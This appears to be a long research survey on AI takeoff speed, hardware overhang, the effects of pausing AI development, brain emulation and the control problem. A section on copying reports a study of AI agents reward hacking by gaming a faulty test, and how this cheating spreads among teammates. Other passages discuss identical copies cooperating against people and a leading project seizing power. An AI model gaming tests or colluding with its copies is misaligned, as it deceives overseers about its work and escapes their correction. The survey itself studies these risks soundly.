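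Most of the uncertainty comes from how fast efficiency is improving. Tadepalli averaged four estimates, giving half the weight to one based on the price of running open models. That estimate alone would put the efficiency returns at about 1.4. The lowest estimate, which counts only improvements that help equally at every scale, would put them at about 0.1. An explosion never happened in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency growth, but it happened in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

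The model leaves out the computing needed for experiments, which is the bottleneck that worried Epoch AI. Tadepalli mentions an alternative measure of research effort that includes this computing and grows at 1.15 a year. Using it would lower the efficiency returns to 0.80, too low for an explosion. On the other hand, the model cannot represent full automation of research, and it counts AI that chooses research directions better than any human only as a gain in efficiency.

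Neither ratio includes the number of copies available at the start. In this model, a bigger overhang makes an explosion happen sooner if both conditions hold, but it can't cause one otherwise.

### Whether fast growth could last

Thorstad thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who expects an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence grows at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Such an unusual claim, Thorstad argues, needs unusually strong evidence, so it isn't enough to show that an explosion is possible or that a few considerations favour it.

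The main reason for doubt is that good ideas usually become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish get caught first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014, but only because the industry increased its research effort about 18-fold.

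The returns condition already allows for ideas getting harder to find, and the chip example meets it. If chips doubled in capacity every two years, they doubled about 21 times over that period, while yearly research effort doubled only about four times, which gives an *r* of about 5. Eth and Davidson report a similar figure for AI chips. No explosion followed because better chips don't do the research on the next generation. So falling productivity alone doesn't rule out an explosion once AI does the research.

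Thorstad's doubt about how long the growth could last is harder to answer. World population growth accelerated for much of the twentieth century, and a well-known 1960 model projected an infinite population by 2026, but growth slowed instead. All the estimates of *r* come from periods when people did the research and hardware was growing. An explosion would need *r* to stay above 1 through many further doublings without human researchers or hardware growth. Eth and Davidson accept that *r* must eventually fall to zero. They don't know where the limit is, but see no reason to expect it to be just above human level.

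A thousandfold gain in software efficiency would let the same chips run a thousand times as many researchers, but it wouldn't necessarily make each one more intelligent. Thorstad criticizes a claim about how intelligent each machine becomes, so one could accept his criticism and still expect a very large number of human-level researchers.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, about 10,000 copies worked together on a single research problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that these agents, running at once, proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The question had been open for about 90 years. The agents took 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens, which would take over 2,000 years of working days at the speed of human thought. OpenAI told reporters that the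 work cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

The agents worked in groups, some trying to prove that the breakdown happens and others that it doesn't. OpenAI encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then collected the most useful ideas from each and passed them on. This approach reduces the duplication that makes λ low. The project also shows that a company can organize thousands of copies into a working research effort within days, whereas hiring and organizing 10,000 mathematicians would take years.

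The Navier–Stokes result doesn't show how much the number of agents mattered, because OpenAI reports no comparison between different numbers of agents on the same problem. If the pace of research grows as the number of researchers to the power 0.4, 100 agents would have needed about 23 days, but they would have needed a year if the work divides up perfectly. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity, in around 50 hours. But that problem was easier, and OpenAI gave its solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes and switched those agents to a better version of the model partway through.

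The agents may also have started from a promising position. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had been working on the problem with a similar method, according to Scientific American. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI adopted their method after hearing of their progress. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, but it started the project because of a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems.

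Mathematics also suits large numbers of copies unusually well, because the agents could work mostly by thinking and a computer could check the finished proof. The check took another 17 hours. AI research needs experiments that occupy chips for days or months, so even a perfect result in mathematics would be weak evidence about ρ.

### Signs of acceleration in AI research

Two months later, OpenAI released data that some people took as a sign that AI was already speeding up AI research. *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, tested on text from the company's own code. This loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text before developers train it for particular uses, so lower is better.

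Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

The timing fits the idea that automated researchers caused the change, but OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. It also says that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. In *gw's Shortform*, a set of forum comments, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI fixed problems that had held back its pretraining for two years, applied the human research that had accumulated in the meantime, and then trained larger models with computing power it already had. If so, OpenAI did use a hardware overhang, but to train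 larger models rather than to run more automated researchers.

The shape of the curve could also be partly a measurement problem. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that Toby Ord suspects this distorted the curve, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Mowshowitz also points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though OpenAI's models improved a great deal in that period through other kinds of training. A sevenfold change in this number therefore doesn't mean that AI progress changed sevenfold.

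METR's study of Anthropic is better evidence that AI labour speeds up research. METR credited AI with most of a twofold speed-up. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that METR saw no bottleneck or steep diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, but that Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the published version. Outsiders can't check that analysis, the part most relevant here. The study also can't separate the effect of running more agents from that of running better ones, because Anthropic did both.

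METR has tested more directly what happens when people spend more on AI labour. In a public competition called the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and since 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric...* reports that METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, improved it by about 1 and 1.5 percent. Human volunteers needed roughly $2,500 of work for each percent. The agents were competitive on small budgets but fell behind on larger ones, as we would expect if extra copies brought low returns. But these models are older than the one that solved Navier–Stokes, and each agent worked alone on a program that people had already improved dozens of times.

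### Emulated researchers

Emulated researchers would duplicate work and wait for results much as living ones do. Unlike the systems in Tadepalli's model, they could do every research task that people do at a computer, so only the efficiency condition would matter. A project could also choose whom to scan. If the guesses in Lifland and Kokotajlo's survey are right, copies of the best researcher would be worth far more than copies of an average one.

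Efficiency here means how many emulated researchers a given amount of hardware can run. Shulman's feedback loop is the same as Eth and Davidson's, with emulations in place of AI systems. In the earlier table of his emulated engineers, efficiency doubled each time knowledge either doubled (*r* = 1) or quadrupled (*r* = 0.5). Progress doesn't accelerate in either case. Hanson expects programmers to find large efficiency gains easily at first and then struggle, which amounts to an *r* that starts high and falls. Efficiency would then rise quickly before slowing down.

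The experiments would be harder than in ordinary AI research. Each time programmers simplify an emulation, they have to run it to test the result. If that takes 20,000 chips, each test uses as much hardware as one emulated researcher. If the emulation runs at the speed of a living brain, checking that its memory and personality stay stable for a month would take a month. Tests on animal brains or single brain regions would need less hardware, but might miss the changes that matter most in a person.

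Emulated researchers could work on designed AI instead, but they would then compete with its experiments for chips. At the memo's price of about $350 million a year, one emulated researcher costs as much as 350 human researchers paid $1 million each. Until emulations become much cheaper, a company would do better to hire people and run experiments on the 20,000 chips that one emulation would need. Even a large stock of suitable chips would add very few researchers before then.

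## Whether pausing AI development builds up an overhang

Spare hardware could also build up because of a policy. If governments or companies stopped training more capable AI while factories went on making chips, developers would have more hardware when they resumed. They might then progress faster than they would have done without the pause. The argument has three premises:

1. Chip-makers keep producing during the pause.
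2. The pause ends, and developers can use the new chips freely.
3. Ideas for using the extra hardware wait, so developers can apply them at once.

If the stock of chips grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, a little slower than Epoch AI's recent figure, it will multiply by 2.5ᵗ during a pause of *t* years.

| Length of pause | Growth in the stock of chips |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 4% |
| 6 weeks | 11% |
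| 60 days | 16% |
| 90 days | 25% |
| 1 year | 2.5 times |
| 3 years | 16 times |
| 5 years | 98 times |

Factories would have made these chips even without a pause, so in the simplest case, developers who resume can catch up with where they would have been but can't get ahead. The pause may therefore gain less time than its length suggests. A forum post, *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, distinguishes this claim from the stronger one that pausing does more harm than good, which needs a further argument. Heninger (2023) gives one such argument in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, that if AI catches up very quickly, safety researchers have less time to work with each new generation of models, and society has less time to get used to it.

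A pause could also add to the overhang in the original sense. If it came just before human-level AI and lasted three years, the world's chips could run 16 times more copies of that AI when it arrived than without the pause. Developers might instead use the extra hardware to train a bigger model. Each copy would then need more computing power, so the number of copies would rise by less.

### Testing the premises

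According to the forum post, hardware progress depends on demand from AI companies, so a pause would slow it. A commenter objects that the leading chip-maker started out selling graphics cards for video games, and that people would keep using existing AI models during a pause. Video games can't explain present spending on AI chips and data centres, but the use of existing models explains part of it. Epoch AI estimates that running existing models took up 44 percent of OpenAI's hardware in 2025.

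Companies plan data centres much more than 90 days ahead, so a pause that short would hardly affect their orders. A three-year pause probably would, because companies do much of this spending in the expectation that models will improve. If the stock of hardware grew by a factor of 1.5 a year instead of 2.5, after three years it would be 3.4 times its initial size instead of 16 times.

Heninger doubts that a long ban would simply end, because the people who got it passed would still defend it, while the companies that opposed it would have less money and influence. For example, in 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences halted experiments that combine DNA from different sources. A conference at Asilomar replaced the ban with strict guidelines the following year, and the rules are still tighter than before the ban. Investors and researchers may also move to other fields during a ban, and researchers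 would be slower than investors to return.

Whether algorithms keep improving during a pause depends on what the pause forbids. If it covers only the largest training runs, researchers can continue smaller experiments, using chips that the large runs no longer need. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that the computing available for experiments determines how fast algorithms improve. They estimate that better algorithms make training about 3.5 times as efficient each year. If that continued through a three-year ban on large runs, and hardware added a factor of 2.5 each year, developers could resume with about 670 times the effective compute they had before the ban (2.5³ × 3.5³). If the ban also stopped the experiments, they would have about 16 times as much, all from hardware.

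The figure of 670 is probably too high. Some of the most important algorithmic changes help mainly at large scale, and nobody could test those during the ban. Whitfill and colleagues also tested only part of their model. They found that the length of task an AI model can handle rises fairly steadily with training compute in two model families, but this doesn't show that new ideas come from experiments.

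The overhang argument's premises are most likely to hold for short pauses, but a short pause adds few chips. A pause of many years could build up a huge surplus, though it would also give chip-makers more reason to cut production and politicians more chances to extend the ban. The argument is strongest for a pause of one to three years that covers only large training runs and has a fixed end date.

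### Interruptions in other technologies

In a study for AI Impacts, Heninger looked for this pattern in other technologies, meaning cases where a technology improved steadily, stopped for some outside reason, and then quickly returned to its old trend because something it relied on had improved in the meantime. Heninger checked 21 case studies of technological progress and a database with 135 entries on costs and production, several hundred graphs in all, and found no clear example.

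The closest example of an overhang was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during the war, but private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, but progress stopped again before they quite reached the old trend. After an earlier pause, the record didn't catch up at all. Few people spent much money on record-breaking cars, and Heninger suggests that someone might have fitted a jet engine sooner if the technology had mattered more.

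Optical cables fit the pattern better on a graph, with a clear trend, a pause and a rapid return to the trend. But the pause came from a technical problem, because the fourth generation of cable needed three important changes at once, while most needed only one. Particle accelerators also progressed in bursts, as engineers exhausted one design and invented another. Both cases resemble the late breakthrough that Shulman and Sandberg described more than a pause imposed from outside.

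The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while industry in general became more efficient. Heninger couldn't find comparable figures for the cost of making alcohol before and after the ban. People drank less after it than before, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in price. Participants in a discussion of the study also considered the US navy between the world wars, which may have shown something like an overhang. Other great powers' navies didn't, and the size of a navy depends mostly on international politics.

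Nuclear power is a comparable case. Reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s, until safety rules helped reverse the trend. Supporters of looser rules hope for a tenfold fall in construction costs, but a return to the old trend would require a fall of more than a hundredfold.

This evidence is weaker than several hundred graphs might suggest. Heninger describes only a few cases in which an outside interruption began and then fully ended. In one of them the technology partly caught up afterward, and the most useful data for Prohibition are missing. A reader commenting on the AI Impacts blog objected that progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may be limited by computing, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. The objection is reasonable, since computing accounts for more than half of the recent growth in effective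 compute. But AI is also one of the main sources of demand for the chips it uses, whereas fast cars had no effect on the market for jet engines.

Heninger concludes that an overhang is plausible enough to worry about but shouldn't be the default expectation. After a pause, progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate, if it resumed at all.

### How much time a pause gains

Two papers by Gan calculate the effect of hardware growth during a slowdown. Both take the first premise for granted by assuming that a laboratory's computing power quadruples every year whatever happens to AI development.

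The table applies Gan's takeoff equation to a laboratory that pauses at the start of the 18-month takeoff. In this equation, research speeds up with the square root of computing power.

| Length of pause | Takeoff after the restart | Delay to the end of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | None |
| 3 months | 16.1 months | 1.1 months |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
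| 36 months | 3.6 months | 21.6 months |

If hardware also stopped growing during the pause, takeoff would still last 18 months after the restart, and a 12-month pause would cause a 12-month delay. If hardware kept growing, the same pause would cause a delay of less than six months.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a pause greatly reduces the danger even though progress is faster afterwards. If two rival countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent. If both pause for 12 months and continue their safety research, it falls to 27 percent. It falls to 7 percent with a 24-month pause and 2.3 percent with a 36-month pause. Each month of safety research reduces the danger from every later model, so the countries keep the benefit when development speeds up.

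Gan's calculation leaves out the worry that an overhang could rush developers into mistakes. Gan assumes that the danger of training a stronger model depends on how much stronger it is, not on how quickly developers build it, though fast progress still leaves less time for safety research. Gan also chose the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause without hardware growth would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, so the benefit of pausing is partly assumed. For these figures, Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the first country completes its takeoff. If it continues until the second country has finished too, the risk is 79 percent with a 24-month pause and 99 percent with a race.

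### Using the extra chips for safety

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* proposes a way to keep the extra hardware from speeding up development. Gan calls it "learn-then-replay". For a year, the laboratory puts all its computing into safety research. It then develops AI at the original speed, which now takes a smaller share of its hardware:

½ × original computing = ⅛ × four times the original computing

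Every level of ability arrives exactly a year late, and the takeoff still lasts 18 months. Seven-eighths of the computing goes to more safety research. In Gan's scenario, this lowers the risk of catastrophe to 8 percent, from 75 percent at full speed.

Gan wants to keep each company's monthly risk below about 1.6 percent without delaying any level of ability by more than a year. Learn-then-replay achieves both as long as safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the scenario assumes. No schedule can achieve both if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive, and nobody has measured how productive it actually is.

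Customers would get no service for 30 months, until the takeoff was over, and without their payments the laboratory could hardly afford to quadruple its computing every year. A milder version works if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. Its learning phase lasts 7.5 months, and customers would lose about 4 percent of the value they would have received over five years.

Someone would also have to enforce the limit on capability research after the pause, when companies would have the most to gain from breaking it.

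### Why extra chips weaken an agreement

*Agreements Have a Clock* focuses on a different danger, that growing hardware makes cheating faster. In its main example, the second-place country is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because it gets much of its progress from the leader's ideas and has less to copy as the gap closes. If both countries pause, their AI stays at the same level while their computing power grows. A secret project started one year into the pause would then need only 8.6 months to catch the leader, and one started after two years would need 5.7.

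The other country has to discover the project within that time. Let *w* be the months available and *m* the intensity of monitoring, measured as the expected number of detections per month while a secret project is running. With the costs and benefits that Gan assigns to each country, cheating doesn't pay if

*m* ≥ 0.383 ÷ *w*

Neither country would pay for an *m* above 0.0556, so *w* must be at least 6.9 months. After 18.9 months, *w* falls below that minimum, and the countries have no reason to keep paying for the agreement.

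Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months. If the agreement also commits both countries to equal safety research, it can last 25.5 months at the original cost. If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement lasts only 10.9 months. If the countries have equal computing power but one is still six months behind, the agreement can't begin unless monitoring becomes cheaper.

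The exact dates are unreliable because Gan had no evidence for some of the values assigned to the countries. The minimum level of monitoring would miss a secret project 68 percent of the time, and it deters cheating only because the assumed penalty for being caught is large enough. The effect of hardware on the agreement is more reliable than the dates. If an agreement also stopped computing from growing, the time available to catch cheating would stay the same. Inspectors who already count chips to verify a pause could also check a limit on new chips.

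### The proposals made in 2026

Most of the proposals made in 2026 ask for slower progress rather than a halt. In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Daniel Eth's comparison with driving, in which a pause means braking and pacing means not attaching a rocket engine to the car. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to make AI safer. Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available.

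*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls for legal limits on how fast AI can improve AI. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The stock of chips would grow by 16 to 25 percent in that time. By Gan's rule, 25 percent more computing makes research only about 12 percent faster. The chips would also stay in use, because the company could keep working with its older models. The wait would therefore delay the new model's contribution to research but create only a small surplus of hardware.

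Such a rule has other risks. Gan tested a delay in using new models for research and found that it lowered the danger posed by the leading country's own AI from 75 to 68 percent. But if a rival country kept racing, the delay raised the global danger from 80 to 87 percent. The delay slowed the leader mainly in the late stages of takeoff, which let the rival catch up when AI was most dangerous.

Anthropic has already introduced shorter waits. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks. It also won't use a new frontier model to improve later ones for the first 14 days after training. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, so it will get some use from the delay. OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little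 over two weeks, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* (The Indian Express). Little hardware can accumulate during waits this short. They have a larger effect on competition, since Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Other proposed pauses could last much longer. A September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) calls for laboratories to negotiate a slowdown that outsiders can verify, and to cooperate until safety work has clearly overtaken capability work. That could take months or many years. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China would pause in 2035, when AI matched top human experts, and restart in 2040. Chip growth of 2.5 times a year is very unlikely to last that long, but even doubling every year would leave 32 times as much hardware in 2040 as in 2035. Whether a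 pause also limits hardware therefore matters much more for Plan A than for a 90-day wait.

Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian countries might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks Amodei whether a pause would still be undesirable if every relevant country joined. How many countries join also affects the overhang, because only a broad agreement could limit chip production worldwide. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that even a meaningful slowdown would need several leading laboratories in more than one country to agree.

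### How a long pause could change the route

A ban on large training runs would hold back language models but not neuroscience or small experiments. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like algorithm could be trained on a single gaming graphics card, somebody could discover it during the pause, and inspectors watching data centres would probably miss the work. Researchers who could no longer train larger language models might also start looking for alternatives. After three years, whoever found the algorithm could have 16 times as many chips on which to run copies, so the pause might end in a more abrupt takeoff than if there had been no pause. This would require such an algorithm to exist and the supply of chips to keep growing. If the pause reduced demand for chips, the jump would be smaller.

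Whole brain emulation would need a much longer pause to arrive first. If Schons's date of the late 2040s is right, five extra years would probably not be enough. A 20-year ban might be long enough, but if computing per dollar doubled every two years, the same budget would buy about 1,000 times as much computing by the end of the ban. There would then be plenty of hardware to run copies of the first emulation, unless the agreement had also limited chips.

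## What each route means for the control problem

The control problem is how to ensure that a machine more capable than its makers does what they intend. A fast takeoff makes it harder because people have less time to notice and correct mistakes. Suppose a thorough safety review takes three months. A company could finish six reviews during the 18-month takeoff in Gan's scenario, but only one would fall in the last three months, when half of the progress happens. It couldn't finish any if a system became superintelligent within a two-week training run, which Byrnes considers possible.

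Bostrom thought a hardware overhang would cause other problems too, and *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to that part of his book, lists several. Plentiful hardware lets developers rely on brute force, so they may build a system they understand less well. It also makes the system harder to contain, because a few stolen machines are enough to run it. And it helps small projects compete with large ones, which Bostrom thought were more likely to take safety seriously.

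A late breakthrough would also catch people unprepared. *Why early singularities are softer* warns that the first developer would have a lot to gain from compromising on safety. Sandberg wanted institutions ready in advance and mentioned deliberately slowing Moore's law. But he doubted that anyone would maintain expensive protections against something that seemed unlikely.

Takeoff speed also affects how many projects are in the lead. A project six months ahead of its rivals would complete a two-week takeoff alone. In a three-year takeoff, its rivals would stay close behind. A lone leader can use some of its lead to work on safety without being overtaken, but nobody can stop it if it makes a mistake or wants to seize power. Several leaders can restrain one another, but competition gives each a reason to hurry.

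### One flaw in every copy

Copying changes the risk even if each copy is as trustworthy as an average person. Suppose 1 percent of job applicants would sabotage their employer. A company that hires 10,000 people gets about 100 saboteurs and 9,900 colleagues who might catch them. If the company instead copies one randomly chosen applicant 10,000 times, there is a 99 percent chance that none of the copies are saboteurs and a 1 percent chance that all of them are.

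The same is true of emulations and designed systems. On either route, the company can test one copy thoroughly before making the rest, and install a correction in all of them. But identical copies may cooperate against everyone else. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) describes groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. Shulman thought such groups could help solve global coordination problems but might also override human values.

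Testing one copy alone may not reveal how it behaves among others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Vaid gave the agents programming tasks with one wrong test, which correct code always failed, and told them not to write code that cheated the tests. An honest agent could submit code that failed, or stop and report the problem.

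In most of the experiments, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, often labelled "accepted" or "rejected". The table gives results from several experiments with the same OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

| Agent's situation | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, before anyone had submitted work | 33% |
| Teammates had submitted only honest work | 4% |
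| A teammate's cheat had been accepted | 94% |
| An audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| An AI reviewer had judged the cheat, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The 33 percent came from a single sentence telling agents that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty file cheated.

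Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later, but it reached 12 percent where they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, and 2 percent of the others did.

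Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. In teams, 82 percent of warned agents cheated when the system had already accepted the cheat, compared with 20 percent when the cheat had no label.

Cheating sometimes carried over to new work. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a second problem, compared with 32 percent of agents that had started with an empty file. But the effect nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, no agents cheated on the second problem.

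Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. The experiments covered only one kind of task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Still, a company that tested gpt-5.6-luna on its own would have measured a cheating rate of 7 percent and missed the 94 percent rate. With a large hardware overhang, the company might run thousands of copies before anyone had studied how they behave as a group.

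Emulated people might behave similarly. Vaid based the predictions on research showing that people break rules more readily when they see others break them and get away with it.

### Bostrom's three possible advantages of emulation

Bostrom considered three reasons why emulation might be safer than designed AI, and found a problem with each.

One advantage of brain emulation for control is that people already know a good deal about what human minds can and can't do. But this knowledge covers ordinary minds, so engineers can learn little from it about what happens when they try to make an emulation more intelligent. Careful designers might build an AI that is easier to understand, both before and after they change it. Today's language models lack this advantage because developers train them without choosing how they work inside.

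Emulations might also inherit human values. Bostrom replied that copying a person's values might require a very accurate emulation, and *Superintelligence 27* notes that a less accurate one might still do useful work. An emulated engineer could then be productive but lack the original person's conscience. Even a perfect copy might be selfish or cruel, and nobody knows how a decent person would behave after becoming far more intelligent and getting a chance to rule the world.

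The choice of whom to scan might make this worse. Early scanning would destroy the brain, so the first volunteers might be unusually willing to take risks. Projects could instead scan the brains of people who had already died, if the brains were preserved well enough.

Engineers could influence an emulation's motives in some ways. Bostrom suggested simulating the effects of psychoactive drugs, which can already alter people's motivation somewhat. He also proposed upgrading a few emulations at a time while unmodified colleagues checked whether the upgrade had corrupted them. If emulations are as easily influenced as most of Vaid's agents, the checkers would also have to keep the corrupted emulations' work away from everyone else. Moral objections to experimenting on emulated people could delay such tests, and less scrupulous projects might then take the lead.

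The remaining advantage of emulation would be a slower takeoff. Emulations need more computing power than a well-designed AI, so there might be less surplus hardware when they arrive. They might also gain only in speed and number, while a designed AI could use all the computing power to run one far more intelligent mind. Bostrom wasn't convinced that these differences would slow takeoff. His doubt looks stronger now that working out the brain's learning rules, rather than building powerful enough computers, seems likely to be the last step to emulation.

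A slower takeoff could also leave many competing powers instead of one. Bostrom doubted that this would be desirable, because the powers might fail to cooperate on shared dangers. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015) gives examples of what could go wrong. Eckersley, a computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that rival groups of emulations might attack first because they feared being attacked. Competition could also favour emulations that did nothing but work, or that made the most copies of themselves.

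Inequality could grow more easily too. Today, a rich person who wants to run a large organization has to find and manage other people. Eckersley pointed out that an emulation with a thousand times the resources could make a thousand times as many copies of itself, all with the same goal. The slower takeoff would give people longer to respond to these problems, but many powerful groups would have to agree on what to do.

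### Two dangerous transitions

Emulation would probably not be the end of the story. Emulated researchers could go on to develop designed AI, which Bostrom expected to become the more powerful technology. If designed AI comes first, there may be only one dangerous transition, because mature AI would leave little practical use for emulations except preserving particular people. If emulation comes first, there are two:

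total risk = *r*₁ + (1 − *r*₁) × *r*₂

Suppose going straight to designed AI has a 30 percent risk of catastrophe and introducing emulation has a 10 percent risk (*r*₁). Emulation is then the safer first step only if it cuts the risk from introducing designed AI afterwards (*r*₂) to below about 22 percent. The total risk of the emulation route is 28 percent if *r*₂ is 20 percent, and 32.5 percent if *r*₂ is 25 percent.

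Bostrom gave several reasons why the transition to AI might go better if brain emulation came first. A world with many fast emulated minds would be closer to a new AI in ability, and so better able to control it. The gap would be smaller still if the emulations were also more intelligent than most people. The leading project could also have its emulations do years of safety research before a rival caught up.

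In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon gives the example of the atomic bomb, which the United States built four years before the next country. A project with the same lead in emulation that could run its emulations at a thousand times human speed would have 4,000 years of thinking time. Bostrom's example was a six-month lead at 100,000 times human speed, which gives 50,000 years.

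Current hardware probably can't come close to these speeds. Even at five times human speed, the 2026 memo's optimistic limit, a six-month lead would provide only two and a half years of thinking time. If OpenAI used all the chips it had at the end of 2025, it could run about 40 emulations at human speed, which would do 20 researcher-years of work in six months. Hiring 40 people to do the same work would be much cheaper.

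Salamon's argument also depends on plenty of spare hardware when emulation arrives, whereas the hope of a slower takeoff depends on there being little, so supporters of emulation can't fully count on both advantages at once. They could get one after the other if hardware started scarce and the leading project kept its lead until hardware became plentiful. But while hardware was scarce, emulations would spread slowly enough for rivals to catch up.

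Salamon suggests other advantages that don't require extreme speed. A project could save a copy of an emulated person, run a test, and restart from the saved copy as often as necessary. Because emulations would be fairly familiar minds, people could prepare some of the safeguards in advance. Emulated people might also take a longer view, since they could live indefinitely and would already have seen one technology transform the world.

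### Brain-like AI from partial brain research

Trying to emulate a human brain might first lead to AI that is more dangerous than an emulation. Researchers would learn how parts of the brain work before they could emulate a whole one, and AI developers could use those discoveries in systems that aren't copies of anyone. Bostrom thought such brain-like AI might be especially unsafe, because its makers could combine these mechanisms without understanding the result, and it wouldn't have human motives by default.

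Some AI safety writers conclude that emulation research is harmful unless it succeeds completely. A finished emulation might be a trustworthy person able to help protect humanity, but a project that solved only part of the problem would mostly help AI developers. The technologies emulation requires will probably each improve gradually, so a project is much more likely to stop partway than to go straight from nothing to a complete emulation.

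Using machine learning to fill gaps in the data makes this worse. Suppose researchers don't know how a certain type of neuron changes over several hours, so they train a network to replace it. It is easier to find a replacement that works than one that behaves like the original. The finished mind might resemble the scanned person for half a minute and then gradually become something else.

Researchers might try to avoid the danger by leaving out the brain's learning rules, but an emulation that can't learn would be little more useful than a language model. They could also work in secret, though a project large enough to emulate a human brain would struggle to prevent every leak. There is already commercial interest in what might leak. A company called Flourish reportedly has $500 million in funding, and one of its neuroscientists wants to collect data that would help discover the brain's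 "core algorithm".

The memo's author is much less worried, because neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI. An appendix estimates that neuroscience is responsible for about 3 percent of AI progress and that $100 million would be about 7 percent of a year's relevant research spending. Multiplying the two gives 0.2 percent, so the money would bring advanced AI forward by a little under one day for each year remaining until it arrives.

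This average could be misleading if the main danger is a single discovery. Critics of emulation research say that AI developers have taken little from neuroscience because neuroscientists don't yet understand much of what makes brains intelligent. The memo's appendix includes a 20 percent chance in each decade of a breakthrough that saves five years. That raises neuroscience's contribution to 10 percent, but the $100 million would still save only a few days a year on average. This average combines a large chance of no effect with a small chance of losing several years of preparation.

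For takeoff speed, the timing of such a discovery matters as much as its probability. In 2010, Sandberg thought it would be relatively good if emulation research led to AI early, because hardware would still limit the AI. If Byrnes is right, enormous numbers of copies of a brain-like algorithm discovered now could run on the chips companies have bought since then. Work meant to bring about a slow, hardware-limited takeoff could therefore cause an abrupt one.

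Some kinds of brain research may be more dangerous than others. Byrnes, who considers brain-like AI the main threat, has argued that mapping the brain's wiring is good for AI safety. A wiring map shows which neurons are connected but doesn't directly explain how they learn. Salamon is more doubtful, because better computers, brain imaging and computational neuroscience could all help people build brain-like AI as well as emulations. A project that only scanned brains would probably reveal less about the learning algorithm, but it would also leave the hardest part of emulation unsolved.

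### Computer security and openness

Anyone who steals enough computing power could use it to run more emulations. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, therefore argue that emulation looks comparatively safe if computer owners can enforce their rights to computing time, but is more likely to destabilize international politics if that time is easy to steal.

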